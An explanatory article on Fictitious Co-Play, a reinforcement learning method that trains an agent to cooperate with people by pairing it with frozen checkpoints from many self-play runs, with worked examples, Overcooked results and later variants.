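# Training an Agent to Work with People by Pairing It with Past Checkpoints of Other Agents

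## Why agents trained with themselves fail with people

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is a method for training a computer agent to cooperate with people without using recordings of people. Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced it at the AI company DeepMind in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. FCP addresses an older problem, which is that agents that practise only with copies of themselves tend to cooperate very well with those copies but poorly with anyone else. An FCP agent instead practises with a collection of other agents, each frozen at some stage of its own training, including early stages when it was still clumsy.

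### Policies, partners and conventions

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. Two people carrying a sofa upstairs are roughly in this position, since they succeed or fail together. A player's policy is the rule by which it chooses its action from what it has observed. For most of the agents below, the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. J(π₁, π₂) is the total reward that two players with policies π₁ and π₂ can expect to earn together, usually with later rewards slightly discounted.

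Self-play trains an agent by pairing it with copies of itself. It searches for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂), regardless of how either policy would do with other partners. This is harmless in a game with only one good solution, but many games have several.

When two people walk towards each other in a corridor, they pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, but collide if one keeps right and the other left. Keeping right is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to share a task, which works only if both partners follow it. Suppose agents are trained on this game by self-play, with each getting 1 point for passing and 0 for a collision. Every training run will end with a perfect score, but some runs will settle on the right and others on the left, depending on accidents such as the random seed (the number that fixes the network's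 starting weights). An agent from a "right" run and an agent from a "left" run will collide every time. If the two outcomes are equally likely, agents from separate runs will average half a point, the same as if each chose a side at random.

Researchers measure this with cross-play: they pair agents from separate training runs to see whether they can work together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formula for two trained pairs A and B, which lets each pair supply each role once:

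XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ]

If agents score much higher on average in self-play than in cross-play, they depend on conventions they share only with their own training partner.

A best response is the policy that earns the highest expected reward against a given partner or mix of partners. In the corridor, the best response to somebody who keeps right is to keep right. Against a crowd in which 70% keep right and 30% keep left, and with no chance to look first, the best response is still to keep right, and it earns 0.7. (An agent that can see the other walker's first step can do better than that, a possibility on which FCP leans heavily.)

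Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner from the first game, without having practiced together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) considered a fairly narrow case in which separate designers, such as the makers of different self-driving cars, agree on a learning algorithm but cannot compare the policies it produces. Strouse and colleagues also use the term for human partners, who have not agreed on any algorithm.

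Hu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. When self-play works as intended, it always settles on a 1-point lever, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an expected score of 0.11. Strangers should instead pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

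The same thing happens in games that people play. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on a small supply of hints; a perfect score is 25. Hu and colleagues trained one type of self-play agent that averaged 23.97 with its own training partner and 2.52 in cross-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to signal that its partner should discard the first card in the partner's hand, but the partner treated it as a signal to play the second card.

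The researchers also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play with two agents each. People averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and 15.75 with an agent trained by "other-play". Other-play is a variant of self-play that randomly relabels the cards' colours so that agents cannot develop a private colour code. People did badly with the self-play agent even though it was stronger than the agents that scored 2.52, and scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Hu and colleagues treat good cross-play as necessary for success with people, but this result suggests that it is far from sufficient.

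Wolski and colleagues have since tested a related concern, that agents trained with one team's code might play well together only because they share that code. They compared 11 implementations of other-play in a game called Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one, which is practically no difference. This supports using cross-play as a stand-in for testing with other programmers' agents, but it doesn't show how well agents would play with people.

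### Why competition hid the problem

Self-play has produced agents that beat human champions at chess, Go and poker, although those champions were never part of the training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small decision trees to explain why unfamiliar partners are a bigger problem for such agents than unfamiliar opponents.

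In the competitive tree, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the agent plans for the strongest reply. It avoids the branch where a good opponent could hurt it and takes one that guarantees 3 points. If the opponent blunders, the agent gets 7, so a human mistake can only help it. In the cooperative tree, the agent assumes its partner will make the matching move, so it takes a branch worth 8 points. The partner makes the other move, and both of them get 1 point, the worst result in the tree. Unlike planning for a competent opponent, planning for a competent partner doesn't protect the agent's score from the other player's mistakes.

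### The Overcooked kitchens

Carroll and colleagues studied this in a richer setting than a corridor by building a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot (Strouse and colleagues use tomatoes), wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points, and the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with the square in front, which picks up or puts down an object as appropriate.

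The five standard kitchens are still used to test agents, as in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026). In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and paired them all with one another. The results give a fair idea of where the problem is.

| Kitchen | What it demands | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
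|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One tiny room; the cooks must keep out of each other's way | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | A separate room for each cook; one is close to the ingredients and the other close to the serving counter, so each should do what is nearest | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop; both cooks must walk clockwise or both anticlockwise | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | A wall of counters between the cooks; one can only pass ingredients and dishes, the other can only cook and deliver | 199 | 138 |
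| Counter Circuit | A long loop around a counter; each cook can manage alone, but passing ingredients over the counter is faster | 163 | 59 |

The ring poses the same problem as the corridor. Its gap is 118 points, or about six soups a game at 20 points a delivery. Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages show almost no gap, which Gessler and colleagues take to mean that those kitchens allow few high-scoring strategies, so separate runs arrive at much the same one. They also argue that clashing conventions explain less of the gap elsewhere than one might think. They attribute much of it to poor state coverage: an agent meets only a small part of the possible situations during training, and a partner with slightly different timing or movement is enough to create one in which its policy fails.

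That second kind of failure can stay hidden in cross-play. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, and found that a person could disrupt the agents even in Cramped Room just by leaving plates on several counters. The agents would then stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, although they were capable of every step needed for the next soup.

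### Training against a copy of human play

Carroll and colleagues set out to show that self-play agents do badly with people and that even a crude model of human behaviour helps. They first recorded pairs of people playing on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They discarded unfinished games and very weak ones (roughly, those where the pair scored less than one person could have managed alone), which left 12 to 17 recordings per kitchen, or about 18,000 time steps.

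They then split the recordings for each kitchen into two halves and used behavioural cloning, which trains a model to copy a person's recorded actions. The model learns to predict what the person did next from a description of the situation, including the distance to the nearest onion and the state of each pot. The researchers used one half of the data to make a clone for training and the other half to make a second clone, the human proxy, which took a person's place in the tests. Both clones tended to get stuck, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone move at random after three steps in the same position.

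The last step was to train an agent by reinforcement learning with the first clone as its partner. In four of the five kitchens, training had to start with ordinary self-play, because otherwise the agent tended to learn very little and leave the cooking to the clone.

In simulation, self-play agents scored far lower with the human proxy than with themselves, and they struggled to match a clone paired with the same proxy. The agent trained with a clone did much better. Part of any drop is unavoidable because the proxy plays imperfectly, which limits what the team can score. To account for this, the researchers trained another agent directly with the proxy as an upper reference point. Self-play agents scored well below that agent too.

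The test with real people showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of three types of agent: a self-play agent, an agent from a small population trained together, or the agent trained with a clone. The clone-trained agent did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining kitchens. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

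The comparison with self-play is less solid than these figures suggest. Carroll and colleagues dropped 41 games before the analysis. In many of them, the person made no effort to cook and instead got in the agent's way, apparently to find out what would break it. With the uncooperative games put back, the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). A study of cooperation could reasonably leave such games out, or keep them because people will do this to any agent they are given.

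In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only one of the two pots, so an agent would wait by the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring, they usually walked in only one direction and kept bumping into the person until the person gave way. People learned to work around such habits during a game, for instance by staying off the square that the agent always crossed. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why the differences were smaller with people than with the proxy, which could not adapt.

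Carroll and colleagues considered whether the clone might help for some reason other than its resemblance to a person. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so a partner that trains with it encounters a wider range of situations, and that alone might account for the benefit. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. The population method should also have given wider experience, but it failed in the same way. A planning program also did badly with the proxy as long as it assumed an ideal partner, even though it computes its moves afresh from any situation and so doesn't depend on having seen that situation before.

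The argument from the planning program still holds, but the one from the population method is weaker because that population contained only three agents. Strouse and colleagues later trained 32 agents together and found that they did significantly better than self-play. They suggest that a population of three may have lost its variety. Carroll and colleagues had already proposed training with many human models at once, which need not be accurate individually as long as together they cover the range of what people do. FCP goes further by using no human models.

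### What recordings of people cost

Strouse and colleagues give money, labour and possible threats to privacy as reasons for doing without human data. For the kitchens, collecting it was less of a burden than their phrase "onerous and expensive" implies. To build a clone-trained agent for comparison, they recorded 12,000 steps per kitchen, from five games of 1,200 steps with each player's steps counted separately. The 18,000 steps of Carroll and colleagues count each moment of play only once, so Strouse and colleagues used about a third as much data. Half of that went into the proxy for testing.

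At five steps per second, the speed used in their later trial with people, this is 20 minutes of play per kitchen, or 100 minutes for all five. Participants in that trial earned $4.00 plus an average bonus of $6.74 for a 31-minute session. At that rate, paying two people to play for 100 minutes would cost about $70, excluding instructions, spoiled games, platform fees and the work of building the website. By comparison, each agent in their experiments trained for a billion steps, which took between three and eight days. Privacy is also unlikely to have been a pressing concern in a cartoon kitchen, though it would be with recordings of people at work or at home.

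A better reason to look for an alternative to clones is that they imitate people poorly when trained on few recordings. Carroll and colleagues found their clones weak in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, as did Strouse and colleagues. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared clones with the original human recordings by measuring one player's share of the deliveries and share of the pot-filling. In the three kitchens it examined, people divided the work in ways that the clones never did. An agent that trains with such a clone gets no practice with those ways of dividing the work, and a test that uses the clone in place of a person will miss them too. More data would help, but every new task needs new recordings.

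Methods can also use a small amount of human data. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) starts from a general assumption about which policies people are likely to follow and corrects it while watching a person play a single game. It matched cloned models at predicting people's actions and supporting collaboration, with far less data. For Hanabi, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built human proxies from a large collection of human games in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), but deliberately released only 3,079 of the games to encourage methods that need little data. They built the proxies because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. FCP still requires such tests. Strouse and colleagues trained their agent without human data, then recruited 114 people to test it.

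### Fictitious play and the use of past versions

The "fictitious" in Fictitious Co-Play comes from a much older idea about competition. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by always training against its latest version. If that version plays rock, the agent learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. It repeats this cycle and never improves.

In 1951 the mathematician George W. Brown proposed a procedure that avoids this, now known as fictitious play. Each player keeps a record of everything the opponent has done, treats the record as if it were a fixed mixed strategy, and plays a best response to it:

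next move = best response to the average of the opponent's moves so far

If an opponent has recently switched from rock to paper, the player still counts the earlier rocks and responds to both. Over time, average play in rock-paper-scissors approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can exploit. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the procedure finds a solution for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, extended it to games with many successive moves, such as poker, which have too many strategies to list. In their version, fictitious self-play, the agent uses sampled games to learn both its best response and the average of its own past behaviour. Past versions of the agent thus remain as opponents in training, which keeps the agent from forgetting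 how to beat them.

*Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2005) showed that Brown's original procedure, in which players update in turn instead of simultaneously, converges in a large class of games called nondegenerate ordinal potential games. Roughly, these are games in which a single score rises whenever any player improves their own position. In a common-payoff game, the shared reward is such a score, so the result applies except in some games with ties. But convergence does little to prepare a player to work with strangers. Suppose two people who pass each other in a corridor every day both keep right on the first day. Each has only seen the other keep right, so both keep right from then on. Fictitious play has then settled on a single convention, as self-play does, and either person will still collide with a stranger who keeps left.

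Strouse and colleagues therefore used past checkpoints (copies of an agent saved during training) for a different purpose in a cooperative game, as weaker partners with whom the new agent must still get soup served. An early checkpoint of a cook wanders about or blocks the way, and one from midway through training delivers about half as much soup as the fully trained cook.

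## The two training stages, step by step

Strouse and colleagues published FCP as a short piece of pseudocode with three settings: the number of partners N, the interval at which to save checkpoints, and a filter for choosing which checkpoints to keep. With the values from their main experiments, the procedure runs like this:

1. Create 32 neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights.
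2. Train each network by self-play for a billion steps, separately from the other 31, and save a copy every 10 million steps. Each run produces 100 checkpoints.
3. Keep three checkpoints from each run: the first, the last, and the one whose reward is closest to half that of the last. The partner pool now holds 32 × 3 = 96 policies.
4. Freeze all 96, so that their weights can no longer change.
5. Create one more network, the cooperator. For each episode (one complete game), draw its partner at random from the pool, with an equal chance for each policy.
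6. Let the two play together and update only the cooperator. Repeat for a billion steps.

The first three steps make up stage one, and the rest make up stage two.

### Stage one: making the partners

The 32 partners share one learning algorithm and differ only in their random seed, which is enough for them to settle on different conventions.

Each network receives a small colour image of the seven-by-seven block of squares around its own cook, along with its previous action and reward. The image is the same size in every kitchen, so one network can learn all five, whereas Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each. Players earn 20 points per soup, plus 1 point for each tomato they put in a pot. Without the tomato points, an untrained agent moving at random would have to complete the whole chain of steps by luck before it earned anything.

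The middle checkpoint is the halfway point in reward, not in training time. Skill rarely rises evenly during training. An agent may make no progress for a long time and then improve quickly, so the copy from halfway through the run could be useless or nearly as good as the final one. Some later versions of FCP do choose checkpoints by training time. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) saved their FCP partners at 10, 20 and 30 million steps of a 30-million-step run. Their pool therefore contained no untrained agents, and its earliest checkpoints were not guaranteed to be weak.

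Following the original pseudocode exactly also produces a slightly different pool from the one Strouse and colleagues describe. They call the first checkpoint a randomly initialised agent, but the pseudocode saves its first copy only after 10 million steps. That is a third of the training run in Kang and colleagues' experiments, so the difference could matter.

Including an untrained partner makes sense only if a competent player can compensate for its mistakes. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) adapts FCP to a task in which one agent provides vertical stability and the other controls lateral thrusters. An untrained agent on the lateral thrusters causes repeated unrecoverable failures, which teach its partner nothing useful. The paper's pool therefore contains agents from 33%, 66% and 100% of the way to peak performance.

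Stage one also needed changes. When both agents learned from scratch, they failed too badly to make progress. When they started from a policy that could already do the task, there was no gradual improvement to take intermediate copies from. The solution was to train new lateral agents from scratch alongside frozen main agents that were already competent. The Forced Coordination kitchen poses a milder version of the same problem, because the cook at the pots depends on the other cook for every ingredient.

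Researchers choose the filter using their own judgement. Strouse and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, because selecting a diverse set of partners by hand takes time and the researchers' biases can affect how the final agent behaves.

### Stage two: training the cooperator

The cooperator's training aims for the highest average score over the whole pool:

π_C = arg max over π of (1/|P|) × Σ J(π, πᵢ), summed over every πᵢ in P

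Here P is the partner pool, |P| is the number of policies in it (96), and πᵢ is one of those frozen policies. As before, J(π, πᵢ) is the total reward the two can expect to earn together. "Arg max" means the π that makes the average largest. That policy is the cooperator, π_C, so the cooperator is a best response to a partner drawn at random from the pool.

J itself is a discounted sum:

J(π, πᵢ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

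Both players receive the reward rₜ at step t, and E is the average over all randomness, including the randomness in both cooks' actions. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Strouse and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a soup delivered 100 steps from now counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of one delivered immediately.

Each game with a randomly drawn partner gives a noisy estimate of the sum over all 96 partners, so training doesn't need to compute the sum directly. After games, the learning algorithm slightly adjusts the cooperator's weights to favor actions that turned out better than expected. Over many games, these adjustments improve the cooperator's average result across the partners.

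*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compares this objective with the one a designer would ideally use, which is the average score over all the people the agent will meet. Nobody knows how human policies are distributed, so the pool stands in for the people. Uniform sampling in effect prepares the cooperator for a population in which a third of partners are untrained, a third are about half as good as an expert, and a third are experts. Other methods weight the pool differently. *PopGen* (2026), which uses computer programs as partners, gives the cooperator more practice with the partners it does badly with.

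The cooperator isn't told which partner it has drawn, so it needs a memory to work this out from the other cook's behaviour. The networks of Strouse and colleagues include a long short-term memory (LSTM) with 256 units, which carries information from one step to the next. The training algorithm traces the effects of what the LSTM stores over stretches of 100 steps, or 20 seconds at the speed of the later trial with people. The cooperator's weights no longer change once training ends, so it can adjust to a new person only through this memory and what it currently sees.

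### What the training costs

The 64 weaker partners are checkpoints saved during runs that have to happen anyway, so they take some disk space but no extra training. The runs themselves take a lot of computation. FCP needs 33 of them, including the cooperator's, for a total of 33 billion steps of play. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent on one graphics processor (GPU) for three to eight days, and agents in larger populations took longer. A self-play agent has a population of one, so its run probably took close to three days. At three days each, the 32 self-play runs would take 96 GPU-days, and the cooperator would add up to eight more. With 32 GPUs, the self-play agents could train at the same time, and the whole procedure would take about 11 days.

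A less obvious drawback of the checkpoints is that the cooperator practices less with each partner. A billion steps split among 96 partners is about 10 million steps with each, compared with about 31 million if there were only the 32 fully trained partners.

Strouse and colleagues chose 32 runs because larger pools brought little further improvement, and later researchers have mostly used fewer. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used the same two stages but varied the kitchens as well as the partners.

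| Version | Separate runs | Checkpoints from each run | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 32 | Untrained, half of final reward, fully trained | 96 |
| *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* | 15 | 33%, 66% and 100% of peak learning | 45 |
| Kang and colleagues | 10 | 10, 20 and 30 million steps | 30 |
| Gessler and colleagues | 8 | Three, including the final one | 24 |
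| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | Early, middle and late | 18 |

Training has also become much faster. Zhang and colleagues trained each agent for 3 billion steps, three times as many as in the original work, but each stage took only about a day. Their simulator runs 4,096 kitchens in parallel on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU and completes about 30,000 steps per second.

Kang and colleagues report that FCP took an average of 3 hours 12 minutes per kitchen, including the time to build the pool, against 1 hour 33 minutes for plain self-play. That is only about twice as long, so the ten partners presumably trained at the same time. FCP still needed 11 runs of 30 million steps, which is 330 million steps per kitchen or 1.65 billion for all five. The original experiments used 20 times as many steps.

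It is less clear how far the budget can shrink before the method stops working. *Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration* (Ordonez, 2022), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, rebuilt a small version with about 25 million steps in total on one consumer graphics card. With a human proxy, the agent scored slightly higher than the published scores of Carroll and colleagues' self-play and population-trained agents. Its results varied a lot from seed to seed.

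The small gain doesn't show that FCP needs a large budget. Ordonez tested only Cramped Room, where self-play agents from separate runs already work well together, so different conventions in the pool had little to add. The agent also had no LSTM, so it couldn't remember what its partner had been doing.

The computation needed for the first stage normally grows in proportion to the number of partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduces it by letting all the partners share most of a single network. Each partner has only a small decision module of its own, and an extra term in the training objective pushes the modules towards different actions in the same situation. But sharing a network gives up the complete separation between runs that FCP relies on for variety.

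### Why the partners must stop learning

Training 32 agents together in one group might seem simpler than training 32 separately and then adding a 33rd. Strouse and colleagues used this alternative, population play, as a comparison: they paired the agents at random for each game, and every agent kept learning throughout. (The name is not quite settled, since *PopGen* uses "population play" for training with frozen partners.)

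Population play can lead all the agents to adopt the same convention. Suppose 32 walkers are learning together in the corridor game, where each successful pass earns a point, and 20 of them keep right while 12 keep left. Keeping right earns about 0.63 points per meeting, and keeping left about 0.38. The left-keepers can do better by switching, and each switch makes keeping right more attractive for the rest. Before long, all 32 keep right, and they are no better prepared for a stranger than self-play agents are.

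Now suppose the 32 walkers are frozen at the original 20–12 split and a 33rd is trained with them. If it always keeps right, it earns the same 0.63, and no amount of training will make the other 12 switch to the right. It can earn more only by watching which way the other walker is heading and responding. Strouse and colleagues freeze the partners for this reason. Since the partners cannot learn, the cooperator has to adapt to them.

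Strouse and colleagues cite *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) for the claim that population play makes agents alike. *Pick Your Battles* points out that if every agent trains against every other, they all have the same objective, which does little to encourage variety. In one demonstration, the researchers trained two groups of 15 agents on a small game with three winning strategies. The agents that played everyone in their group moved from strategy to strategy together, while the agents that played only themselves went their own way.

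The games in that study were competitive, however, so it supports the claim about cooperation only indirectly. If anything, the pull towards uniformity should be stronger in a common-payoff game, because copying the majority is rewarded in the corridor but makes a player easy to beat in rock-paper-scissors.

Hui and colleagues describe six ways to train a main agent alongside a population, which differ partly in how the partners are rewarded. In some, a partner earns its reward from games with the main agent, so the two can develop habits that suit only each other. In others, it earns its reward only from games with itself. FCP is of the second kind, and it also requires the partners to finish learning before the cooperator begins.

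*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had learned together in a version of Overcooked where the two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking. They succeeded in every game with their training partners, but in only 18.75% of games with agents from other runs. Many pairs failed even when both agents had learned to make the same salad, which suggests that they had also come to depend on private signals. Each agent trained with only one partner, so the result is probably worse than it would be with a population of 32.

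Biswas and colleagues also prove that if each new agent trains only with frozen partners, and the first partners use no private signals, then under some further conditions no later agent will acquire any. FCP does not meet the condition on the first partners, because they come from self-play, where such signals arise. Freezing stops the cooperator and its partners from inventing a new code together, but the partners may still use 32 codes developed in self-play.

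Training with frozen partners has a drawback, because people adapt as they play. In the same salad game, Biswas and colleagues trained several kinds of agent with fixed partners. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but those built on earlier methods succeeded only 35% to 56% of the time with new partners that adjusted to them. The test did not include FCP, but FCP's partners have a similar weakness. They have a memory, so they can react to the cooperator during a game, but each practised only with itself and so had no reason to learn to accommodate a stranger.

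A partner can still adapt its behaviour after its weights are frozen. Biswas and colleagues first trained a set of partners to go along with whichever salad the other cook chose, then froze their weights and trained the final agent with them. After this training, each type of agent they tried did better with adaptive partners, with success rates between 68% and 92%.

### A worked example with two doors

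The following two-round game is small enough to work out a best response by hand. In each round, the cooperator can go to door A, go to door B or work alone. If it meets its partner at a door, the team earns 1 point. Working alone earns the team 0.3 points whatever the partner does, and waiting at a door where the partner doesn't turn up earns nothing. After each round, both players see what the other did.

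The pool contains three partners. One always goes to door A and another always goes to door B, like experts from two separate training runs. The third is idle and represents an untrained checkpoint, though a real one would be more likely to wander at random.

| Cooperator's plan | With always-A | With always-B | With idle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A in both rounds | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
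| Try A first, then respond to what the partner did | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| Work alone first, then respond | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.07 |

The first row shows how an agent would act after self-play in a run that settled on A. It earns the maximum score of 2 with partners that also settled on A and 0 with the others.

The second row shows the best response to the pool. The cooperator tries A in the first round. In the second round, it returns to A if the partner was at A, goes to B if the partner was at B, and works alone if the partner was at neither door. This raises the average to 1.1, and all of the improvement comes from the second round. An agent that could not remember the first round would average at most 0.67.

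If the pool had contained only the two experts, the best response would still be to try A and then go where the partner went, for an average of 1.5. But the agent would never have trained with a partner who stayed away from both doors, so it would not have learned what to do next in that case. It might work alone and collect 0.3, or it might go back to A and wait. Waiting would lose at most 0.3 points in a two-round game, but in a longer game the agent could keep waiting until the end.

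Adding weak partners can also make the cooperator worse with strong ones. If the reward for solo work rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and all three partners stay in the pool, trying A first earns 2, 1 and 0.4, an average of 1.13. Working alone first earns 1.4, 1.4 and 0.8, an average of 1.2, so it becomes the best response. But the cooperator then averages only 1.4 with the two experts, when it could have averaged 1.5 by trying a door straight away. It gives up those 0.1 points to do better with a weak partner it may not meet.

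Whether this insurance is worthwhile depends on how many idle partners are in the pool. Let p be their share, with the rest split evenly between the two experts, and let s be the pay for solo work, assumed to be less than ½. Compared with trying a door, starting alone gains s with an idle partner and loses ½ − s on average with an expert. It is therefore the better plan when

p × s > (1 − p) × (½ − s), which simplifies to p > 1 − 2s

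The share of idle partners has to exceed 40% at s = 0.3, but only 20% at s = 0.4. A third of the partners in this pool are idle, which is between those thresholds. A third of the agents in Strouse and colleagues' pool are also untrained, only because their filter keeps one untrained checkpoint from each run. A different filter could produce a bolder or more cautious cooperator from the same 32 runs.

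The example also breaks one of the further conditions in the theorem of Biswas and colleagues, that a single policy can do as well as possible with every partner in the pool. The cooperator has to move before it has seen anything, and it must go to A to earn 2 points with always-A but to B to earn 2 with always-B, so no policy can do both, however good its memory is.

Games in the kitchens last hundreds of steps, so a cautious start should lower the score by a smaller proportion than it does in a two-round game. But when Kang and colleagues paired each agent with a copy of itself in the ring kitchen, self-play agents scored 287 and FCP agents 159. Preparing for weak partners may explain some of that gap. Another possible reason is that an FCP agent never practises with a copy of itself, and a third is that it spent only about a third of its 30 million steps with fully trained partners. When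 the partner came from a different training run, the self-play agents' score fell to 41, while the FCP agents scored 166.

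## What separate training runs supply: different conventions

An FCP cooperator learns to handle unfamiliar conventions only if its training partners' conventions differ from one another. Strouse and colleagues leave that variation to chance, because their 32 self-play runs differ only in the random seed.

### How a random seed settles a convention

In the corridor game, an untrained network might keep right 51% of the time. Its partner is a copy, so it does the same. Keeping right then earns 0.51 points per meeting and keeping left earns 0.49, so training makes keeping right slightly more common. That widens the difference in reward, and the process continues until the agent always keeps right. A seed that starts the network at 49% produces an agent that always keeps left. Luck in the first few games can also determine which side the agent learns to keep to.

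Strouse and colleagues write only that separately trained partners "can arrive at different arbitrary conventions", and "can" is the right word. If a task has k conventions and each run is equally likely to settle on any of them, then N runs will on average cover

k × [1 − (1 − 1/k)^N]

With four possible conventions, a pool of four runs contains 2.7 of them on average, and a pool of eight contains 3.6. With 32 runs, the chance of missing at least one convention is about 1 in 2,500.

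That is the favourable case, since some conventions are much harder to find than others. If only one run in a hundred discovers a particular convention, a pool of 32 has a 72% chance of missing it. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) describe a more extreme case in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their game, Blind Bandits, two players each make a series of left-or-right moves without seeing the other's moves. With three moves each, they earn a reward S if the first player starts with left and the second ends with left, regardless of their other moves. They earn a different reward, G, only if the first player starts with right, the second ends with right, and all four other moves are left.

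Two agents that move at random earn S in one game out of 4 and G in one out of 64. An untrained first player therefore earns an average of S/2 by starting left and G/32 by starting right. Unless G is worth more than 16 times S, the first training updates favour left, which makes G even harder to find. A new seed hardly changes these odds, so 32 runs would probably produce 32 agents that play for S.

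Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* that varying the training settings doesn't guarantee meaningfully different policies, and that biases in the algorithm or the game can repeatedly lead agents to the same solution. They add that it would be worrying if small variations did produce variety, because the algorithm would then be unreliable. FCP benefits from this unreliability. If a training method's runs all ended in compatible conventions, its agents would be better at zero-shot coordination with each other, but FCP would get 32 partners that were much the same.

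### How many runs are enough

Strouse and colleagues varied the number of training runs that supplied an FCP agent's partners, trying six values. They tested each agent with the human proxy in 540-step games and averaged the results over the five kitchens.

| Self-play runs (N) | Soups delivered per game | Gain over four runs | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | none | 0.3 |
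| 8 | 9.1 | +0.7 | 0.4 |
| 16 | 10.2 | +1.8 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 10.6 | +2.2 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 10.4 | +2.0 | 0.3 |
| 128 | 10.8 | +2.4 | 0.6 |

Going from 4 training runs to 32 adds 2.2 soups, or 26%, and takes eight times as much first-stage computation. Beyond 32 runs, the differences are smaller than the spread between seeds.

The two directions around the ring kitchen cannot explain this curve on their own. If each run were equally likely to settle on either direction, four runs would include both 87.5% of the time and eight runs more than 99% of the time. If direction were the only difference that mattered, the benefit would be nearly complete at N = 8, but about two thirds of the improvement between 4 and 32 runs came after N = 8. The runs presumably also differ in subtler ways, such as which pot the agents fill first or what they pass across a counter. Some of the gain may also come from wider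 state coverage, which extra partners would provide even if they all followed the same convention.

The plateau is also hard to interpret. Perhaps 32 runs include every convention that matters in these kitchens, or perhaps later runs only repeat the conventions that self-play finds easily. Tests with a single partner can't show which is true, especially when that partner is a clone that never divides the work in some of the ways people do. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may require an unrealistically large pool.

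### Four seeds and four meeting points

*PopGen*, from October 2026, directly examined which conventions a set of seeds finds. In one of its games, two players earn 2 points if they meet at the same landmark, and there are four equally good landmarks. The researchers trained five sets of four self-play agents and recorded where each agent usually met its own copy. One set covered all four landmarks, three sets covered three, and in the last set all four agents chose the western landmark. On average, a set covered 2.8 landmarks.

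*PopGen* attributes this to self-play having no mechanism that promotes variety. Self-play does lack one, but 2.8 is very close to the 2.7 that chance predicts for four runs with equal odds. Even the set with four identical choices isn't very surprising, since the chance of at least one such set in five is about 8%. Of the 20 agents, seven favoured west, six south, four east and three north, which is also compatible with equal odds. If the odds are equal, 32 runs would almost certainly have covered all four landmarks. The experiment is therefore good evidence against pools of four, but only weak evidence against using seeds in general.

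*PopGen* proposes replacing the self-play partners with programs written by a language model. The model writes many short descriptions of players, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in the pot, picks the best, and turns each of those into a Python program. A second model checks whether the program's behaviour in play fits the description, and a third suggests corrections. The checks and corrections repeat until the fit is good enough or the attempts run out.

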